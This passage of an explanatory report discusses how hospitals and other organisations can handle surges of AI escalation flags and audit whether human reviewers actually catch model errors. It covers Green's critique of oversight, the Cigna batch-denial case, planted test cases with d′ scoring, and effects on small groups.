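A new disease can also cause a surge of alerts. Wong and colleagues (*JAMA Network Open*, 2021) counted the alerts from a widely used sepsis program at 24 American hospitals around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Daily alerts rose by 43 percent while the number of patients fell by 35 percent, so alerts per patient roughly doubled. The University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts in April 2020. The program measured the risk of sepsis, not how unfamiliar a case was, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because many COVID-19 patients were gravely ill. But nurses and doctors still had to respond to all of them.

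Shared causes also limit the benefit of pooling reviewers. A regional team can absorb the extra work when one hospital buys a scanner, just as Waymo's agents can focus on a blackout in one city. Pooling helps much less when a new disease or a faulty software update reaches every hospital in the region in the same week.

### How to handle a surge

One ruling for a whole class of cases saves the most work, provided the cases are alike. With Waymo's new blackout marker, for example, one decision about a region replaces many separate confirmations. The hospital could check a random sample of images from the new scanner. If the model makes no errors on a sample of 60, its error rate on that scanner is probably below 5 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes 300 images without an error. Reviewing those takes 25 hours, compared with 33 hours for all 400 images from a single day.

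The ruling may be to stop flagging such cases or to stop using the model on them. The lung tumour software discussed earlier was about as accurate on scans from other manufacturers' machines, so a hospital could reasonably have stopped flagging those scans. The lung-sound app almost always failed with a different stethoscope, so the right ruling would have been to stop using the app with that stethoscope.

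A wrong ruling affects every case it covers. The agent's "No" in Austin sent one car past a school bus, but the same answer applied across a whole city could have sent hundreds of cars past school buses. Each ruling should therefore have a narrow scope and an expiry date, and reviewers should keep checking a few cases. The hospital also has to recalibrate the detector for the new scanner. If it turns off the flags instead, it will no longer notice unusual patients among those 400 images.

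Reserve staff are useful when the cases differ too much for a single ruling. But the hospital would need about six extra reviewers, who would have nothing to review on most days. Doctors with other duties could be on call instead, though in an epidemic they would probably be busy already. Waymo told San Francisco's supervisors that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but KQED reports that the company's representative could not say how many people Waymo had added.

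The order in which staff answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some of the stopped cars were blocking others, so agents may need to free certain cars first. He warns that sorting requests poorly can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. In a hospital, answering requests in order of arrival would leave an urgent case behind hundreds of routine ones.

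A fallback that needs no reviewer avoids the queue, but it must be safe even when many cases use it at once. One car can reasonably wait at a dark traffic signal as a precaution, but waiting there becomes a hazard when hundreds of cars do it. Smith wants the industry's standard for a "minimal risk condition", the state a car should reach when it can't continue, to include a minimum level of safety. California defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash, but doesn't specify that the car must be out of traffic. In a hospital, a repeat scan is a sensible default for five flagged patients, but 440 repeat scans in a day would overwhelm the radiology department. Ordinary care without AI is a better default, as long as the hospital still has the staff to provide it.

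When neither a ruling nor a fallback is ready, the hospital should suspend the software for the affected cases. It can decide in advance to do this when the queue is longer than reviewers can clear by the deadline. With a one-day deadline, the hospital in the example would suspend the software for the new scanner once more than 84 cases were waiting, which would happen on the first day. The software could continue making the other 600 daily predictions while the reviewers checked their sample.

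How much disruption a suspension causes depends on what the software was doing. If it only advised doctors, they can go on reading the images without it. If it had been clearing images by itself, someone has to read all 400 a day, so the hospital may have to postpone routine screening. Suspending early makes this easier to manage, because the backlog is still small. Taxis can also return to the depot more easily if they are suspended before the streets are jammed.

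## How to tell whether the review works

A hospital has to find out whether patients got better decisions because a person looked at their cases. The figures it collects for staffing, such as the number of flags and the length of the queue, don't measure this. Its reviews may prevent very few errors even if it has a good detector, enough reviewers and a plan for surges.

### Green's case against human oversight

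In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that human review of these algorithms usually fails. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on how people should oversee software that helps governments make decisions. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 stress that staff can use their own discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

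Green finds little evidence that human review works. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign off on every result. Reviewers with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged a face recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were, and American judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants. Explanations of how the software works can make people trust its wrong answers more, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Agencies also tend to buy software because it predicts better than their staff, but they rely on the same staff to catch its mistakes.

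Green also objects that oversight shifts blame onto the people who use the system. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false face match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers who used it, although the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green would instead require agencies to show, before they adopt any software, that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve it.

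An escalation rule for unfamiliar cases avoids part of this criticism because it sends experts only the cases where they may do better than the model, while most of Green's evidence concerns people who check predictions of every kind. But the point about blame applies fully. A company could train its software only on patients aged 60 or younger, add a flag for older patients, and hold the doctor responsible when a 70-year-old is harmed. Tschider would prevent this by moving liability from the human reviewer to those who design, test and govern the system.

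### Replies and later evidence

Some of Green's readers have proposed conditions for effective oversight. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), the reviewer needs the power to change the decision, enough information to judge it, the self-control to act on that judgement, and the intention to prevent harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that the errors have to be detectable. This seriously limits oversight for unfamiliar patients, because a wrong recommendation for the 70-year-old may look reasonable when the reviewer sees it.

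The best evidence since Green's article comes from a study of bail decisions, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023). It found that 90 percent of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. This supports Green's view of the typical overseer, but an average can hide a few people whose overrides are valuable. A hospital should therefore assess each reviewer separately where it has enough cases.

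There is little evidence on how well human review works in everyday practice. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial tasks. A hospital therefore has to test its own reviews to find out whether they work.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to test human oversight. An auditor with a checklist would confirm that the reviewer has had training and that the system has a stop button. An empirical test would have reviewers monitor the software for a set time and count how many bad outputs they detect and correct. The empirical test is much more informative, but it needs people who can run such studies, and someone has to decide whether to repeat it after each software update or change of staff. The paper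 suggests starting with a checklist and adding a test when the result is unclear. That seems too lenient for an escalation rule, because a review can pass a checklist without anyone examining the cases.

### A review that took 1.2 seconds

A record that a qualified person with the authority to decide approved a decision doesn't show that the person examined the case. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had found a mismatch between the patient's diagnosis and the test or treatment, and former employees said the doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening a patient's file. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months.

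Cigna (2023) replied that the process, called PxDx, uses simple software to match billing codes and involves no AI. It applies to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after the patient has received them, and its refusals make up less than 1 percent of the company's claims. Cigna also said that most patients pay nothing extra when it refuses a claim this way.

Several patients sued Cigna. The judge wrote that a doctor "allegedly cannot even provide oversight" at 1.2 seconds per request (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). A judge deciding a motion to dismiss has to assume that the allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. The judge dismissed some claims and let others proceed. In its response to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an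 "algorithm".

Cigna's software looked for mismatched codes, not unfamiliar patients, and many of the claims were probably routine. The case still shows that a hospital should check its own records for very short review times, approvals in batches, and decisions by people who never opened the file. Cigna already had much of this information, since it sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how many cases they had cleared.

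### The audit, measure by measure

The hospital first needs to know how often the model was wrong about flagged patients, which is different from how often those patients were unfamiliar. In the earlier example, the software flagged 670 of 10,000 patients, and 180 of those flagged were unfamiliar. Suppose the model errs on 9 percent of unfamiliar patients and 3 percent of familiar ones. It is then wrong about 31 of the 670 flagged patients, or 4.6 percent, although 27 percent of them are unfamiliar.

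**Errors among unflagged cases.** The 4.6 percent error rate among flagged patients means little without the rate among unflagged patients. In the same example, the model is wrong about 281 of the 9,330 unflagged patients, or 3 percent. That rate is lower, but 90 percent of the model's errors are in this group, where no reviewer will see them.

The hospital can estimate the error rate among unflagged patients by having experts check a random sample. If they find nine errors in a sample of 300, the true rate could be between about 1.5 and 5.5 percent. Estimating it to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 cases, or more than 90 hours at five minutes each. If the model predicts something the hospital records anyway, such as death or readmission, the hospital can check every prediction against its records without extra expert review. Otherwise, the experts should judge flagged and unflagged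 cases together without knowing which are which, or they may look harder for mistakes in the flagged ones.

**Changed decisions.** Next, the hospital should count how often reviewers changed the model's answer and whether they were right to. The benefit is

errors prevented = wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled

Suppose one team changes 40 of the 670 answers, correcting 22 errors but making 18 correct answers wrong, for a net reduction of four errors. Another team changes only 15, correcting 14 and spoiling one, for a net reduction of 13. The second team is more useful, although it overturns far fewer answers. Green notes that some official guidance treats frequent agreement with software as a sign that the human role is nominal. But a hospital that set its reviewers a quota of overturned answers would reward the first team. The FDA's figures on drug impurities also count changed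 predictions without showing how many of the changes were right.

Checking whether a reviewer's change was right can be difficult, because the decision affects what the hospital later sees. If a reviewer orders treatment that the model advised against, nobody learns how the patient would have done without it. Angelova and colleagues faced this problem with defendants whom judges kept in jail, and had to develop statistical methods to handle it. A hospital can make the analysis easier by assigning flagged cases to suitable reviewers at random, so that differences between reviewers don't simply reflect who got the harder patients.

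It is better to count the reviews that were too short for anyone to have read the record, and those in which the reviewer never opened it, than to rely on the average review time. A few long reviews can raise the average enough to conceal hundreds of instant ones. Speed alone doesn't prove neglect, since radiologists often read a mammogram in under a minute.

**Planted cases.** The most direct test of reviewers is to put old cases with known answers into their queue. Some of the model's predictions should be wrong and some right, because a reviewer who overturned everything would catch every error. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell right from wrong from a general tendency to object. The usual measure of that ability is

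d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of wrong predictions the reviewer overturns, F is the share of right ones, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose the hospital plants 50 wrong predictions and 50 right ones. A reviewer who overturns 40 of the wrong ones and 5 of the right ones has a d′ of 2.1. Another who overturns 45 and 40 catches more errors but has a d′ of only 0.4, little better than someone who objects at random.

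The planted patient records should resemble the patients the rule is meant for, such as people over 60 if the training data had none. Staff can also enter some of these records before the detector runs, to see whether it flags them. They must remove every planted record before anyone acts on it. Reviewers should know that the hospital plants records, but not which ones. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, the test may overstate how well reviewers usually catch errors, because people find rare targets harder to spot.

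### Why a low overturn rate is ambiguous

Suppose three hospitals each review 1,000 flagged cases and correctly overturn 20 of the model's answers. Each hospital has an overturn rate of 2 percent, but for a different reason.

| | Good model | Poor detector | Inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers overturned | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Model errors among flagged cases | 2.2% | 2.2% | 12% |
| Model errors among unflagged cases | 1% | 6% | 3% |
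| Planted errors caught | 91% | 91% | 17% |

Planted cases show which hospital has inattentive reviewers, who corrected only 20 of the model's 120 errors. Reviewers at the other two hospitals caught nearly every error, so the low rate there means that the flagged cases contained few errors. The sample of unflagged cases shows how those two hospitals differ. One has a model that is rarely wrong about any patient, while the other has a model that is often wrong and a detector that flags the wrong patients for review.

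Reviewers who score low on planted cases may lack the knowledge or time to catch the errors, or may fear that disagreeing with the software will slow them down, so a low score doesn't prove they are lazy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases where the software is known to be wrong, and making sure that overriding it doesn't harm their careers when managers measure throughput. If reviewers still miss the errors when they have unlimited time, the hospital needs different reviewers.

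### Whether review helps people in small groups

A detector is likely to flag members of small groups more often, because the training data contain fewer people like them. Their cases therefore get more human attention but also take longer. The hospital or lender should measure how the escalation rule affects each group as a whole rather than aim for equal flag rates, since the model may be less reliable for small groups.

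Suppose a mortgage lender receives 10,000 applications, 1,000 of them from people who recently arrived from abroad and have short credit histories. The detector flags 25 percent of these and 5 percent of the rest. Reviews take several days, and the delay causes 2 percent of flagged applicants to lose the home they wanted to buy.

| | Recent arrivals | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 9,000 |
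| Flagged | 250 | 450 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 30 | 27 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 10 | 9 |
| Homes lost through delay | 5 | 9 |
| Net gain | 15 | 9 |
| Net gain per 1,000 applicants | 15 | 1 |

Recent arrivals are five times as likely to be delayed, but they also gain the most from review, if a lost home counts the same as a wrong decision. However, if the underwriters corrected only 15 wrong decisions for this group and changed 15 right ones to wrong, the group would be worse off by the five lost homes. The lender can't observe whether applicants it turned down would have repaid, so a second underwriter should judge a sample of their applications without seeing the first decision.

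Reviewers can also treat groups differently when the software does not. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that judges varied in how closely they followed an algorithm's bail recommendations. As a result, recommending leniency widened the gap between Black and white defendants with the same risk score. Auditors should therefore check whether, among applicants with the same prediction and novelty score, reviewers changed the answer more often or in a different direction for one group.

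Google's CoDoC system probably helped women over 70 by referring more of their cases to clinicians. Review by a dermatologist may help patients with dark skin less, because dermatologists found their photographs harder to diagnose. These studies used past mammograms and photographs, so they couldn't measure delay. To tell whether review helps, a hospital would have to record, for each group, the time from flag to treatment, the extra trips patients made, and the errors that reviewers corrected or introduced.

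If the delay from review outweighs its benefit for a small group, the first remedy is to review that group's cases faster. Raising the flagging threshold for the group would make the flag rates look fairer, but it would leave more of the model's predictions unreviewed for the people least represented in its training data.

### Learning from logged overrides

Each review also produces information that could improve later decisions. *AI Epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) proposes logging what the AI recommended, its reasons, whether the expert overrode it and what the expert did instead. The system would also rate each recommendation for risk, accuracy and fit with the institution's guidelines. It could then warn a doctor that a new recommendation resembles 500 earlier ones that experts rejected. Because the system works from the AI's outputs, a hospital could keep using the log after switching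 to another supplier's model. Tempest-Walters may have a commercial interest in the proposed Logia protocol, because he writes from the address of a company with the same name.

The proposal has two weaknesses for unfamiliar cases. A patient unlike anyone in the training data may also be unlike anyone in the log, leaving no earlier overrides to learn from. The method also counts every override as a failure of the AI. Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied made overrides no better than random, and a system that learned from such people would mostly learn their mistakes. Tempest-Walters wants to check the patterns against real outcomes, which is essential for an escalation rule. The hospital should also give more weight to reviewers who do well on planted cases.

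If the developer retrains the model on reviewed cases and treats the reviewers' decisions as correct, the new model will copy their errors. Reviewers will then overturn fewer of its predictions, which will look like progress. The developer should instead use patients' outcomes as the correct answers for training, or independent expert opinions when outcomes aren't available. It should also keep some reviewed cases out of training to test the new model, and include ordinary cases in training so that the model doesn't get worse at them.

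### What the results should trigger

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that permission to use an AI system should apply to one specific use and be revocable. It says the organisation should write down in advance which results would restrict or end that use, who would decide, and how quickly. It cites a review in which only 9 percent of the documents for FDA-approved AI devices included a plan for studying performance after release. A hospital should choose the values that would trigger a restriction before the audit, so that it can't adjust them to fit the results.

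The hospital should change the threshold when errors fall on the wrong side of it. At the costs assumed earlier, a review is worthwhile if the model's error rate is more than one percentage point above the reviewer's. If the model and the reviewers do equally well on the flagged cases with the lowest scores, the hospital should raise the threshold. If the model is wrong 6 percent of the time just below the threshold and reviewers are wrong 3 percent of the time, the hospital should lower the threshold. If errors are unrelated to the novelty score, the hospital needs another detector.

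Retraining makes sense when the errors cluster in one kind of patient and the hospital has enough reviewed cases with known outcomes. A dozen patients over 60 won't be enough, but several hospitals together might have a few thousand. The flags should stay on until the new model passes a test on that kind of patient.

If retraining fails or there are too few cases to attempt it, the hospital should narrow the model's approved use. For example, it could stop using the model for patients over 60 and send them straight to a specialist.

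The hospital can end the rule when the model does as well as the reviewers on flagged cases and planted cases show that the reviewers are paying attention. It should still check a small sample each year, because its patients will change. But reviewers may instead prevent few errors because they rarely notice when the model is wrong. In that case, most of the model's mistakes will reach patients whether or not the hospital keeps the rule. Unless better training or different reviewers solve the problem, the hospital should stop using the model for patients whose cases are flagged.
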